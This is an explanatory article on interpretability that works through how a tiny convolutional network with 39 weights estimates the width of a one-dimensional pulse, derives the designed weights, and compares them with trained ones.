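# Explaining every weight of small neural networks that estimate geometric quantities

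## The task, the network and the aim of explaining every weight

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets automatically from examples. Because nobody chooses these numbers by hand, a network can work well without its makers knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what computation the numbers carry out. Much of the field's work is on language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers. A few researchers instead train very small networks on simple geometry problems, such as measuring the radius of a disk, and then try to account for every number.

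Thomas Dagès, Michael Lindenbaum and Alfred Bruckstein published the fullest attempt of this kind in 2023. Their smallest network takes a one-dimensional signal with a stretch of different brightness in the middle and estimates the width of that stretch. It has 39 adjustable numbers, and a person could compute an estimate by hand with fewer than two hundred multiplications. Even so, they report that the network was harder to understand than they had expected, and that at first glance they could not tell what it had learned.

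### The parts of the network

The input is a row of 32 brightness values. The first operation on it is a convolution, which slides a short list of weights, the filter, along the row. At each position it multiplies the filter's entries by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. (Strictly speaking this is a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. For learned filters the distinction has no effect on the output, and the looser name has stuck.)

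An edge filter gives a nonzero output only where neighbouring values differ. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example [1, −1], which subtracts from each value the value to its right. Applied to the row 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, it produces 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0, with 1 where the brightness falls and −1 where it rises.

A convolution layer usually also has a bias, a number it adds to every output. With a bias of 0.5, the row above becomes 0.5 1.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 −0.5 0.5. An activation function is then applied to each value separately. The pulse network uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the row becomes 0.5 1.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0 0.5. Without this step, the whole network would compute only a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, and a weighted sum that responds to the width of a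 bright stretch also responds to how bright the stretch is.

The last part is a fully connected layer. In general such a layer gives every output its own weighted sum of all the inputs. Here there is one output, the estimated radius, so the layer consists of one weight for each of the 32 positions and a final bias. Those 32 weights, laid out by position, form the readout map. The complete network is

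R(f) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(h ∗ f + b_h)ᵢ + b_a

where f is the signal, h the filter, b_h the filter's bias, aᵢ the readout weight at position i and b_a the final bias. The filter has five entries. Adding the 32 readout weights and the two biases gives 39 parameters.

A filter five entries wide extends past the row when it is centred near an end, so the network fills the missing places with zeros, as is usual. This keeps the output at 32 values but creates a false edge at each end of the signal, where the background brightness meets the zeros.

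### Training

Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them to reduce a measure of error. For the pulse network, that measure is the mean squared error, which is the difference between the estimated and true radius, squared and averaged over examples. An optimiser works out how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter, moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Training used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, on 10,000 signals taken 32 at a time. The error settled quickly, but training continued for a long time afterwards in case something strange happened late. The choice of squared error matters for reading the results, because a network that can extract nothing useful from its input does best by always giving the average radius.

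The training loss also includes an L2 penalty, a small term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* shows that, under plain gradient descent, each update first multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one and then takes the usual step. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error therefore drifts towards zero. With Adam, the penalty doesn't shrink every weight by exactly the same factor, but it still favours small weights. The pulse network's two biases carry no penalty. The classic edition of Dive into Deep Learning notes that practitioners often exempt biases, especially the output layer's.

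Training can recover a filter that a person would have designed. In the same textbook chapter on convolutions, the filter [1, −1] is first chosen by hand and then learned from scratch, with one run reaching weights of 1.04 and −0.93 after ten steps. But in that exercise, the training targets are the correct filter outputs at every position. The pulse network's only target is one number per signal, the true radius, and its training data doesn't specify what the filter should respond to or what form the readout map should take.

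### The pulses

A pulse is a signal on the interval from 0 to 1 that has one brightness inside a centred stretch and another outside it:

f(x) = F if |x − ½| ≤ r, and f(x) = B otherwise.

F is the foreground brightness, B is the background brightness, and r is the radius, meaning half the width of the pulse. The word "radius" lets the same definition apply to a disk in an image. The network has to estimate only the radius, and a good estimate must stay the same when the brightnesses change.

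For each example the authors draw r from the range 0.05 to 0.45 and B from the range 0 to 1. They then draw F from whatever part of the range lies at least 50/255, or about 0.2, away from B. The fraction comes from the usual 0-to-255 scale for grey levels, and the authors picked this minimum contrast because it lets the eye separate foreground from background clearly. In one version of the data the foreground may be brighter or darker than the background. In the other it is always brighter, which the authors call positive polarity. (The written rule for that version draws F between B + 50/255 and 1, which leaves no room for F once B exceeds about 0.8, so the usable backgrounds must be darker than that.)

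The pulse is sampled at 32 points, the first at x = 0 and the last at x = 1. The samples are then blurred slightly with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1/32, or about one sample spacing, and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10/255 is added to each value. Even the faintest pulse has a contrast five times the standard deviation of the noise, so a person looking at a plot would rarely doubt where the edges are.

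The radius varies continuously, but each sample is either inside the pulse or outside it, so many different radii produce the same pattern of samples. There are fewer than 16 patterns, according to the paper, and its settings imply 13, from a pulse covering 4 samples to one covering 28. The widest pulse leaves two background samples at each end, a margin chosen to limit problems at the boundaries. Because radii that produce the same pattern can't be distinguished, even the best possible estimator, with no noise, would have a typical error of a little under 0.3 of the distance between neighbouring samples.

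### Why a solved problem and so small a network

One can measure a pulse's radius without a neural network by finding the two places where the brightness jumps and halving the distance between them. Such a simple task makes the network easier to explain because little about the data is unknown. A program generates the signals, so the true radius is known exactly. Apart from noise, each signal depends on three numbers, r, F and B, so anyone studying the network can vary one, hold the others fixed and follow the effect through every stage. Wrong estimates can't be due to bad labels or peculiarities of real photographs.

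*A model is worth tens of thousands of examples* (Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein, 2023), a companion study shaped by the same preference, compares networks with methods that engineers designed without any learning. It uses two problems with precisely defined data. The first is recovering blurred, noisy signals, for which the Wiener filter is provably optimal. The second is finding the radius and position of a disk in an image, for which the engineered method is Pointflow, which traces edges by letting points flow along them. The networks needed about 10,000 training examples or more to match these methods. Dagès and colleagues could not get a small three-layer network to train properly on the disks, so they used well-known large architectures. The disks could lie off-centre, which makes the problem harder than the one with centred pulses, but the result does show that a task that is trivial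 for a person with a ruler can still be hard for a small network.

Systems this simple can also help researchers test their analysis tools. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter on toy models in neuroscience, argues that researchers lack a ground-truth understanding of how large models work, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has revealed anything real about them. With a tiny model, researchers can check a tool's results against a known answer. The essay cites a network with a single hidden neuron, on which researchers showed that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works.

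The authors designed the pulse network to be easy to interpret. They used a convolution, which applies the same filter at every position, instead of an unrestricted linear layer, which would have needed 1,024 weights to turn 32 values into 32 others. They judged that a filter with three entries would be too inflexible and that one with many more could be too complicated to interpret. They chose ReLU as perhaps the simplest and best understood activation function. The network has a single channel, meaning one filter with its bias and output, whereas practical networks have dozens or hundreds side by side.

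Dagès and colleagues accepted the risk that their network might be too small for the task. A network with far more parameters than its task requires can reach the same accuracy in many ways, and it may store individual examples along with any general rule. One rule of thumb they cite is to have 10 to 50 training examples per parameter; the pulse network had more than 250. It is too small to memorise its training set, so its accuracy must come from a rule that can be expressed with its 39 parameters. When it fails, the cause is probably a limit of its structure, and the structure is simple enough that one can hope to prove this.

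### What would count as an explanation

One might want to know three things about such a network: what it computes, how it computes it, and why each weight has the value it has.

Describing what the pulse network computes means stating how its output relates to its input, namely that it estimates the radius, with a certain error, for signals of a certain kind. Testing is enough to establish this. Explaining how it computes the estimate means giving the steps in between, including what the filter responds to, what ReLU removes and how the readout map turns the remainder into a radius. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, relate questions like these to three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm.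 They observe that the implementation level of a neural network is already fully accessible, since anyone can inspect every weight and every multiplication. Writing out all the arithmetic for one input even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and consider it a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For the pulse network, it would be a list of 192 multiplications that gives the estimate for only one signal.

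*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires a satisfactory mechanistic explanation to specify both a high-level algorithm and where in the network it is implemented. In a large model, finding that location can be most of the work. The pulse network has only one filter, one ReLU and one readout map, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding out what each part contributes.

Experiments that switch parts off do not settle that. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, which is whether a component affects behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation it performs. The result of a single intervention can fit several accounts of the role, and in their view the field still has no general logic for inferring one kind of finding from the other. For example, setting the pulse network's five filter weights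 to zero makes the output the same constant for every signal. The filter evidently matters, but the result would be the same whether it detected edges, averaged brightness or did something else.

Explaining why each number has its value is the hardest of these aims, and a correct account of the steps may not achieve it. Doubling the five filter weights and the filter's bias doubles the ReLU's output, and halving all 32 readout weights cancels this. These changes alter 38 of the 39 numbers, but the network still computes the same function by the same steps. The task alone therefore cannot explain the sizes of the weights. Part of the reason must lie elsewhere, for example in the L2 penalty, which favours a particular balance between filter and readout map.

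In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give reasons to doubt that anyone can reach these aims for networks that do complicated things. They write that researchers have a complete description of a trained image classifier but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, whereas the short program that trained it is easy to understand. They suspect that understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, but nobody has reduced Go to a manageable list of rules, and knowledge of the visual world may be just as hard to compress. A pulse defined by three numbers is a simple case, like tic-tac-toe. They also say that a useful intermediate language for networks would let people construct a working network directly, without training it.

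Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein set out to do this on a very small scale. They derived by hand the weights and biases an engineer would choose for the pulse task, then compared them with those that training had found. They state that, to their knowledge, nobody had designed every weight of a network before. Taken literally, this claim is too broad. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were already using networks with one to three hidden neurons to implement logical functions. Two months before the pulse study, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gave formulas for all the weights of a two-layer network without biases that adds whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. It also showed that training arrives at approximately the same solution. Researchers have analysed other small networks too. The claim is easier to defend for networks like those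 in the pulse study, which have a convolution and biases and estimate a continuous geometric quantity.

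## How the network measures the width of a pulse

Because every pulse is centred, one edge is enough to measure its width. The right edge lies at ½ + r, so its distance from the middle is the radius r. However, the network's filter, ReLU and weighted sum all work on brightness values, and none of them returns a position. Dagès and colleagues derived weights that let these operations together compute a position that does not depend on the pulse's brightness.

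Their derivation covers positive polarity only, so F is always greater than B. It leaves out blur and noise, and it treats the signal as continuous, which turns the sum over 32 positions into an integral from 0 to 1:

R(f) = ∫ a(x) · ReLU((h ∗ f)(x) + b_h) dx + b_a

The example throughout is a pulse with radius 0.1, background brightness 0.3 and foreground brightness 0.7, so its contrast is 0.4. Its edges lie at 0.4 and 0.6. The network should return the radius, 0.1, even if the two brightnesses change to, say, 0.1 and 0.9.

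### A filter that responds only at the edges

One can sort small filters by the order of the derivative they approximate. An averaging filter, whose entries all have the same sign, counts as order zero. A first-derivative filter compares the brightness on one side of a position with the brightness on the other, so its entries change sign once. The second-derivative filter [1, −2, 1] changes sign twice, and so on. Five entries can change sign at most four times, so the network has room for orders zero to four. (The paper's appendix allows five entries only two changes of sign, which looks like a slip, since it goes on to consider orders up to four.)

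An averaging filter whose entries add up to 1 gives F inside the pulse and B outside it, apart from short ramps at the edges. If b_h is zero or positive, nothing is negative and ReLU has no effect, so the whole network is a weighted sum of brightnesses. A negative b_h can remove the background. With b_h = −0.5, the example's background of 0.3 becomes 0 and its foreground of 0.7 becomes 0.2. But a foreground of 0.9 becomes 0.4, twice as much, although the radius is the same. The estimate is now

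R = (F + b_h) · (integral of a over the pulse) + b_a

and it can ignore F only if the integral is zero. That has to hold for every radius, and then the output is b_a whatever the pulse. Reversing the filter's sign doesn't help, because what survives ReLU is then the background, and its height depends on B.

The filter [1, −2, 1] gives zero on flat stretches. At each edge of the pulse it produces an upward peak of height F − B just outside the pulse and an equally deep downward peak just inside. With a small positive b_h, ReLU cuts the downward peaks to zero, which is useful, but each of them sits right beside an upward peak whose height depends on the contrast. A readout map that varies smoothly gives neighbouring positions nearly the same weight, so a weight of zero that removes the upward peak also removes the downward peak beside it. Giving the two edges opposite weights would cancel the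 upward peaks, but the downward peaks are equally wide, so they would cancel too and the output would again be constant. Dagès and colleagues reject all orders from two upwards for a similar reason, because every edge then produces peaks in both directions and the readout map can't separate them.

A first-derivative filter produces one peak per edge. For example, [−¼, −¼, 0, ¼, ¼] subtracts the mean of the two samples to the left from the mean of the two to the right, then halves the result. Its entries add up to zero, so its output is zero wherever the brightness is constant. (The paper calls such a filter "unbiased", a term unrelated to b_h.) For a bright pulse, the filter gives an upward peak at the left edge, where the brightness rises, and a downward peak at the right edge, where it falls. The peak heights are α(F − B)/2 and −α(F − B)/2, where α is the filter's gain, a factor multiplying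 all its entries. In the example above, α = 1.

If the filter reaches a distance Δ to either side, its response to an edge is 2Δ wide. Five entries cover about 0.16 of the interval, so the example takes 2Δ = 0.16. This is a round figure, since a perfectly sharp edge between two samples affects only four outputs and blur widens the response. The peaks are bell-shaped, but the derivation treats them as rectangles. For the example pulse, the filter's output is 0.2 from 0.32 to 0.48, −0.2 from 0.52 to 0.68, and zero elsewhere.

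### A bias that removes the contrast from one edge

The peaks are now in the right places, but their heights still depend on the contrast. The readout map multiplies the height of a peak by the weight at its position, so a high peak at a small weight can give the same product as a low peak at a large one. At least one edge therefore needs a response of constant height. The bias b_h and ReLU can together provide this, but only within a narrow range of values.

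If b_h is zero or negative, ReLU removes the flat stretches and the downward peak, leaving only the left peak, with height α(F − B)/2 + b_h. With b_h = 0, the height is 0.2 for the example pulse and 0.4 for the version with brightnesses 0.1 and 0.9. The estimate therefore changes with the contrast unless the peak gets a weight of zero, which would leave the network no signal for estimating the width.

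A very large b_h fails for the opposite reason. Brightness lies between 0 and 1, so the contrast can't exceed 1 and the deepest downward peak is −α/2. If b_h is at least α/2, no value falls below zero, so ReLU does nothing and the network is again a weighted sum. Its output then depends on the contrast unless the two edges get equal weights, which make the upward and downward peaks cancel. But equal weights also remove the position of the edges from the output.

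Somewhat smaller values work for some pulses. With α = 1 and b_h = 0.25, ReLU cuts off the downward peak whenever the contrast is above 0.5. Fainter pulses pass through unchanged, and for them the network fails as before. To work for all pulses, b_h must be small enough that even the faintest one has its downward peak below zero. The minimum contrast is δ, about 0.2, which gives the condition

0 < b_h < αδ/2

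or, in the example, a value between 0 and 0.1. The authors suggest the middle of the range, αδ/4, which is 0.05.

With b_h = 0.05, the flat stretches of the example pulse rise from 0 to 0.05, the left peak from 0.2 to 0.25, and the right peak from −0.2 to −0.15. ReLU then sets the right peak to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting signal stays at 0.05 except for a peak at the left edge and a gap at the right edge, where it falls to 0. The paper calls this gap a drop. Its depth is b_h whatever F and B are, because ReLU sets every negative value to 0. If the brightnesses change to 0.1 and 0.9, the left peak grows to 0.45 but the drop stays the same. The right half of the signal therefore depends on the position of the edge but not on the contrast.

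This is also why b_h has to be positive. When b_h = 0, ReLU still cuts the downward peak to zero, but the flat stretches are also at zero, so the peak is indistinguishable from them.

### Reading off the position of the drop

Suppose the signal after ReLU had the value b_h everywhere. The readout map would turn it into b_h · ∫a. The left peak adds to this amount, because it rises α(F − B)/2 above the flat level, and the drop takes something away, because b_h is missing there. With the final bias, the estimate is

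R = b_h · ∫a + (α(F − B)/2) · ∫_L a − b_h · ∫_D a + b_a

where ∫a covers the whole interval, ∫_L a the width of the left peak and ∫_D a the width of the drop.

The brightnesses appear only in the term for the left peak, so the estimate is independent of them only if ∫_L a is zero. Since the peak is narrow, this integral is about 2Δ · a(½ − r), so the weight at ½ − r has to be zero. The left edge can lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, depending on the radius, so this condition applies across nearly the whole left half. The task does not constrain the weights at the outermost positions, but the L2 penalty pushes them to zero. The integral could also be zero if positive and negative weights cancelled within the width of one peak, but the analysis excludes maps that oscillate so fast.

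On the right half, the integral over the drop is 2Δ · a(½ + r). Setting the estimate equal to r gives

b_h · ∫a − 2Δ b_h · a(½ + r) + b_a = r

and solving for the weight gives

a(½ + r) = (c − r) / (2Δ b_h), with c = b_h · ∫a + b_a

The number c doesn't depend on the pulse, so the readout map is a straight line on the right half, with slope −1/(2Δ b_h). In the example this is −1/(0.16 × 0.05) = −125. The line falls because the network measures the edge by how much the drop there takes away from the estimate. A wider pulse has its drop farther from the middle, where the weights are lower, so the drop takes away less and the estimate is higher.

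Another advantage of a straight line is that the integral over a rectangular drop is exactly 2Δ times the weight at the edge, however wide the drop is, as long as it lies entirely within the right half. This is because the mean of a linear function over an interval equals its value at the centre.

### Why the final bias equals the mean radius

The task determines the slope of the line but not its height. Raising the whole right half of the map by a constant changes the output by the same amount for every pulse, which b_a can offset. In the example, the line could cross zero at the far right (c = 0.5). The weight for r = 0.1 would then be 50, and the network would give the same estimates with b_a = −0.28125.

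The L2 penalty settles the matter. It applies to the readout weights and not to the biases, so b_a can take any value at no cost and the best line is the one with the smallest squared weights. That line is centred on zero. It starts at a positive value in the middle of the signal, crosses zero at x = ¾ and ends equally far below zero, so c = ¼. The line that reaches zero only at the far right has a sum of squares four times as large. For the centred line ∫a is zero, and b_a therefore equals c:

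b_a = ¼ and a(½ + r) = (¼ − r) / (2Δ b_h)

The penalty selects ¼ because it is the midpoint of the range that the line has to cover. The radii in the data are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.45, so ¼ is also their mean. The network therefore starts from the average radius and corrects it according to where the drop lies.

We now have values for all the weights in the example. For r = 0.1, the weight at the right edge is (0.25 − 0.1) × 125 = 18.75. The drop subtracts 0.05 × 0.16 × 18.75 = 0.15, so the estimate is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. The table shows how the network processes this pulse, one with twice the contrast, and one with three times the radius.

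| | r = 0.1, brightness 0.3 and 0.7 | r = 0.1, brightness 0.1 and 0.9 | r = 0.3, brightness 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output at left and right edge | 0.20 and −0.20 | 0.40 and −0.40 | 0.20 and −0.20 |
| After adding b_h = 0.05 | 0.25 and −0.15 | 0.45 and −0.35 | 0.25 and −0.15 |
| After ReLU | 0.25 and 0 | 0.45 and 0 | 0.25 and 0 |
| Readout weight at each edge | 0 and 18.75 | 0 and 18.75 | 0 and −6.25 |
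| Contribution of the drop | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Doubling the contrast changes the left peak but nothing computed after it, because the peak is multiplied by a weight of zero. In a network with 32 samples, the integral is a sum, and each weight is a(x) multiplied by the spacing between samples, 1/31. The weight of 18.75 therefore becomes about 0.6.

### Proposition 1 and its assumptions

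Dagès and colleagues sum up the derivation as Proposition 1. It concerns a network with one channel and one ReLU convolution layer that has to estimate the radius of centred pulses of positive polarity. If the filter is an unbiased derivative filter that gives positive values where the brightness rises, then b_h must be positive but small, and the readout map must have the form

a(x) = 0 for 0 ≤ x < ½
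a(x) = β₁ − β₂(x − ½) for ½ ≤ x ≤ 1, with β₂ > 0

In the example, β₁ is 31.25 and β₂ is 125. The proposition is that any successful network with such a filter must have this form, which is a stronger claim than that these weights work. It holds under "mild assumptions" that the paper doesn't list separately. Judging from the derivation, the assumptions are that the signal is continuous and free of blur and noise, that the peaks are narrow rectangles, that the two edges don't interfere with each other or with the ends of the signal, and that the readout map doesn't oscillate over distances as short as the filter.

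Some of these assumptions do not always hold in a network with 32 samples. The peaks are 0.16 wide, so the left peak of any pulse with a radius below 0.08 extends past the middle, where the weights are large, and overlaps the drop. For radii above 0.42, the drop runs off the end of the signal. The data includes both cases, so the derivation is inexact for the narrowest and widest pulses.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the peaks. A peak with sloping sides is below the cut-off only over part of its width, and that part grows with the contrast. For a triangular peak, the area of the drop is 2Δ b_h · (1 − b_h/(α(F − B))) instead of 2Δ b_h. The example network would then estimate a radius of 0.1 as about 0.14 at a contrast of 0.2 and as 0.11 at a contrast of 0.8. A smaller b_h reduces this effect, but it requires larger weights, because the slope of the readout map is inversely proportional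 to b_h. It also makes the network more sensitive to noise. After the filter [−¼, −¼, 0, ¼, ¼], the noise in the data has a standard deviation of about 0.02. With b_h = 0.05, the noise pushes a flat stretch below zero at roughly one position in 200. With b_h = 0.01, this would happen at about three positions in ten, and ReLU would distort the flat level all along the signal.

The choice of filter is less well supported than the rest of the explanation. The paper's main text says that a detailed analysis "proves" the first-derivative filter to be the only correct choice, but the appendix with that analysis calls its arguments intuitive and says that a formal proof "is lacking and left as an exercise". The appendix also considers only filters of a single order, whereas a general filter with five entries mixes several orders.

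The exercise has no solution as stated, because at least one third-derivative filter works. The filter [1, −3, 3, −1] fits into five entries if the remaining entry is zero. At the left edge of a bright pulse it gives −1, 2 and −1 times the contrast at three neighbouring positions, and at the right edge it gives 1, −2 and 1 times the contrast. With b_h = 0.05 and a contrast of 0.4, the values after ReLU are 0, 0.85 and 0 at the left edge and 0.45, 0 and 0.45 at the right edge. If the readout weight is 3 around the left edge and −3 around the right edge, the two edges contribute 3 × 0.85 − 3 × (0.45 + 0.45) = −0.15. At a contrast of 0.8 they contribute 3 × 1.65 − 3 × (0.85 + 0.85), which is also −0.15. Adding a final bias of 0.25 gives 0.10, the correct radius. A readout map that rises in a straight line from −5 to 5 across each half also works for other radii.

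The contrast cancels here because the upward responses at the two edges have the same total. Something remains because ReLU cuts two positions at the left edge and only one at the right. With [1, −2, 1], ReLU cuts the same number of positions at both edges, so that filter fails.

This doesn't affect Proposition 1, which assumes a first-derivative filter, but it does mean that the task alone doesn't determine the filter. Noise, which the derivation leaves out, is a better reason to prefer the first derivative. The third-derivative filter [1, −3, 3, −1] multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by about 4.5, to roughly 0.17, while the smaller responses to the faintest pulse are only 0.2. The first-derivative filter halves the noise, to 0.02, against a peak of 0.1. The L2 penalty also favours the first-derivative design, which has filter entries of up to ¼ and readout weights of up to about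 1, compared with 3 and 5 for the third-derivative design.

### Different weights that give the same estimates

The form of the filter does not determine the values of the weights, because rescaling the readout map can offset a rescaling of the filter and b_h. The example network with α = 2, b_h = 0.1 and a slope of −62.5 gives the same answer for every input as the one with α = 1, b_h = 0.05 and a slope of −125. An explanation can therefore account only for relations between these values. The ratio b_h/α has to lie between 0 and δ/2, and the slope multiplied by b_h has to equal −1/(2Δ).

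The L2 penalty selects one scale. If it applies equally to both layers, it is smallest when the squared filter weights and the squared readout weights have the same sum. In the example with 32 samples and the filter [−¼, −¼, 0, ¼, ¼], this requires multiplying the filter by a little over two and dividing the readout map by the same factor.

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved a limit on this kind of ambiguity for many ReLU networks. By choosing inputs and observing the outputs, one can recover the weights and biases up to the order of the neurons within a layer and a positive scale factor for each neuron. Their method searches for the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off, which can be detected because the output changes at a different rate on either side.

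In the pulse network, each of the 32 positions counts as one neuron. When the signal is flat, every neuron away from the ends has the value 0.05. If one sample in the right half gradually drops, the two neurons with a filter weight of ¼ on that sample both reach zero when it is 0.2 below its neighbours. From then on ReLU holds them at zero, and the output changes at a new rate. The position of this kink gives the ratio of the filter weight to the bias, ¼ to 0.05, but not either number alone, because doubling both the filter and the bias would leave the kink in the same place.

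Rolnick and Körding note that their method also applies to convolutions, but it doesn't account for all positions sharing one filter. This sharing removes most of the ambiguity. The neurons can't change places, since each belongs to a position, and they can't have separate scale factors. Rescaling removes only one degree of freedom from the pulse network's 39 numbers.

However, their theorem may not apply to the designed network, because it excludes a set of exceptional networks. Randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one of these exceptions, but they would also almost never give every neuron in a fully connected network the same filter, so the designed network could be an exception. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists all the exceptions for networks with one hidden layer, which makes it possible to check.

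A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't affect the output, so its incoming weights can take any values unless other neurons share them. Every neuron in the left half of the pulse network has an outgoing weight of zero, but it shares its five incoming weights with the right half, where they do affect the output. Two neurons with proportional incoming weights and biases could split their outgoing weight in any proportion, but the pulse network has no such pairs because neurons at different positions cover different samples. It also has no neurons without incoming weights, which would contribute only a constant.

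The last exception comes from the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Reversing the sign of everything inside a ReLU changes its output by a linear term, and in a group of neurons these terms may cancel. Ramakrishnan gives an example with two inputs, x and y:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6
= ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

All three neurons have changed sign, but the function is the same. In the pulse network, reversing the sign of the shared filter and its bias reverses all 32 neurons together. The linear terms don't cancel there because the readout map slopes across the right half, which leaves a weighted sum of brightnesses. If the designed network keeps its single filter, rescaling is therefore the only change that preserves its output on every possible input.

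The weights of deeper networks are harder to determine from the functions they compute. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how often randomly initialised networks have no ambiguities beyond reordering and rescaling. The probability fell towards zero as they added layers and rose towards one as they made the layers and the input wider. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings without further ambiguities. They also found settings in which no neuron is superfluous but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

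Reversing the order of the pulse network's five filter weights and of its 32 readout weights produces another kind of twin. The twin's output for any signal equals the original network's output for the signal's mirror image. A centred pulse is its own mirror image, so both networks give the same output for it. In the twin, the drop appears at the left edge and the right half of the readout map is zero. The outputs differ for an off-centre pulse with edges at 0.3 and 0.6. Its true radius is 0.15, but the original network uses only the right edge and returns 0.1, while the twin uses only the left edge and returns 0.2.

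*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) separates weight changes that preserve the output for all inputs from those that preserve it only on particular data. A weaker type preserves only the average loss over a distribution. Mirroring preserves the output on clean pulses. With noise it preserves only the average loss, because the noise in a given signal isn't symmetric and the original and mirrored networks make different errors on it. The training data can't favour either version, so the random start and the order of the examples determine which one training reaches. Raising the readout line and lowering b_a also preserves the output only on pulses, and the first-derivative and third-derivative designs agree only on pulses. Only rescaling preserves the output for every signal.

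A larger experiment also shows that agreement on the training data can leave weights undetermined. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the weights of a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, by training other networks to imitate its outputs. The imitation was close on the digits, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but the error was about 5 on pictures of clothing, and the recovered weights pointed in largely different directions from the true ones. They attribute the failure to having too few images to constrain the network's 407,000 parameters. Adding rotated or flipped copies didn't solve the problem, they suspect because such copies hardly vary the input to the hidden neurons. Recovery was almost perfect once they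 instead added images in which random noise had made all the pixels brighter or all of them darker. Clean pulses are a far narrower set of inputs than digits, since they vary in only three numbers and, away from the edges, always give the neurons of the pulse network the same value, b_h.

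## How closely trained weights match the designed ones

Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein had already trained networks when they derived the design, so the form of the readout map was not a blind prediction. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.005 and default settings otherwise, and generated 10,000 signals each for training, validation and testing. Proposition 1 covers only pulses of positive polarity, and for these the trained weights largely take the form it requires.

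### The learned filter and readout map

The trained filter is a first-derivative filter, like the designed one. The trained readout map also has the designed shape. Its weights are small on one half of the signal, and on the other half they run from positive near the middle, through zero, to negative near the end. The main visible difference is that the trained map has noise-like oscillations where the designed one has a straight line or zeros.

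The authors compare the trained and designed weights by eye and give no numerical distance between them. Their error tables cover only trained networks, so the designed network has no published error. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would mean little, because rescaling can change 38 of the 39 numbers without changing any estimate. A fair comparison would use quantities that rescaling doesn't change. If the design is right, the final bias should be close to 0.25, the ratio of b_h to the filter's gain should be between 0 and about 0.1, and the slope of the readout line multiplied by b_h should be about −6.

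The derivation also treats the signal as continuous, which 32 samples approximate only crudely. The authors therefore trained further networks on pulses without noise or blur, at resolutions of up to 256 samples. (Their text gives the lowest resolution as 13 samples, but the caption of the matching figure gives 16.) They kept the filter at five entries throughout, so it covers about 0.16 of the interval at 32 samples but only 0.02 at 256, which brings it closer to a derivative at a single point. They did not let the filter grow with the resolution because a larger filter could have become more complicated.

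They present these runs as plots of the filters, the readout maps and the estimates, without error values. Under the design, the weights should run between the same two values at every resolution, apart from any rescaling due to the L2 penalty, and such plots could test this. As the samples move closer together, the drop gets narrower, so the readout line has to become steeper. But the weight at each sample is the height of the line multiplied by the spacing, and the spacing shrinks by the same factor as the line steepens.

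### What the pixel errors show

The authors trained and tested a separate network at each of three noise levels, with 32 samples per signal. They report the root mean squared error in pixels. The first and last rows of the table, added for comparison, are not in the paper but follow from its settings.

| | Pixel error |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean radius (calculated) | 3.7 |
| Trained network, noise 10/255 | 1.07 |
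| Trained network, noise 5/255 | 0.79 |
| Trained network, no noise | 0.54 |
| Limit set by the sampling alone (calculated) | 0.3 |

The radii are spread evenly over a range of 0.4, so their standard deviation is 0.4/√12, or 0.115. Multiplying by 32 gives 3.7 pixels. For the last row, the radii that produce one pattern of samples span 1/31 of the interval. Guessing the middle of that span leaves a typical error of about 0.009, or 0.3 pixels.

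Both calculations use a factor of 32, which is the number of samples, D, although the authors write that they multiply by D/2, which would be 16. They say they want to map the range from 0 to ½ onto the range from 0 to D/2, which takes a factor of D. They evidently used D, because they give a disk in the middle of the range a radius of about 8 pixels, which is 0.25 × 32. With a factor of 16, both calculated figures would be half as large and the trained networks would look much worse.

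The network estimates the radius much better than a constant guess would, accounting for about 92% of the variance at the highest noise level and about 98% without noise. Removing the noise cuts the squared error by about three quarters. Most of the error would have remained if the network had picked up something only loosely related to the radius, such as the total brightness of the signal. In a plot of the estimates against the true radii, the scatter is about the same at every radius, as one would expect if noise were the main cause. Removing the noise reduces the error far less for a network trained on both polarities.

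This is good evidence that the network measures the radius, but little evidence of how, because the mirror-image network and the design with a third-derivative filter would also become more accurate as the noise fell. The evidence for the particular mechanism comes from the shape of the weights.

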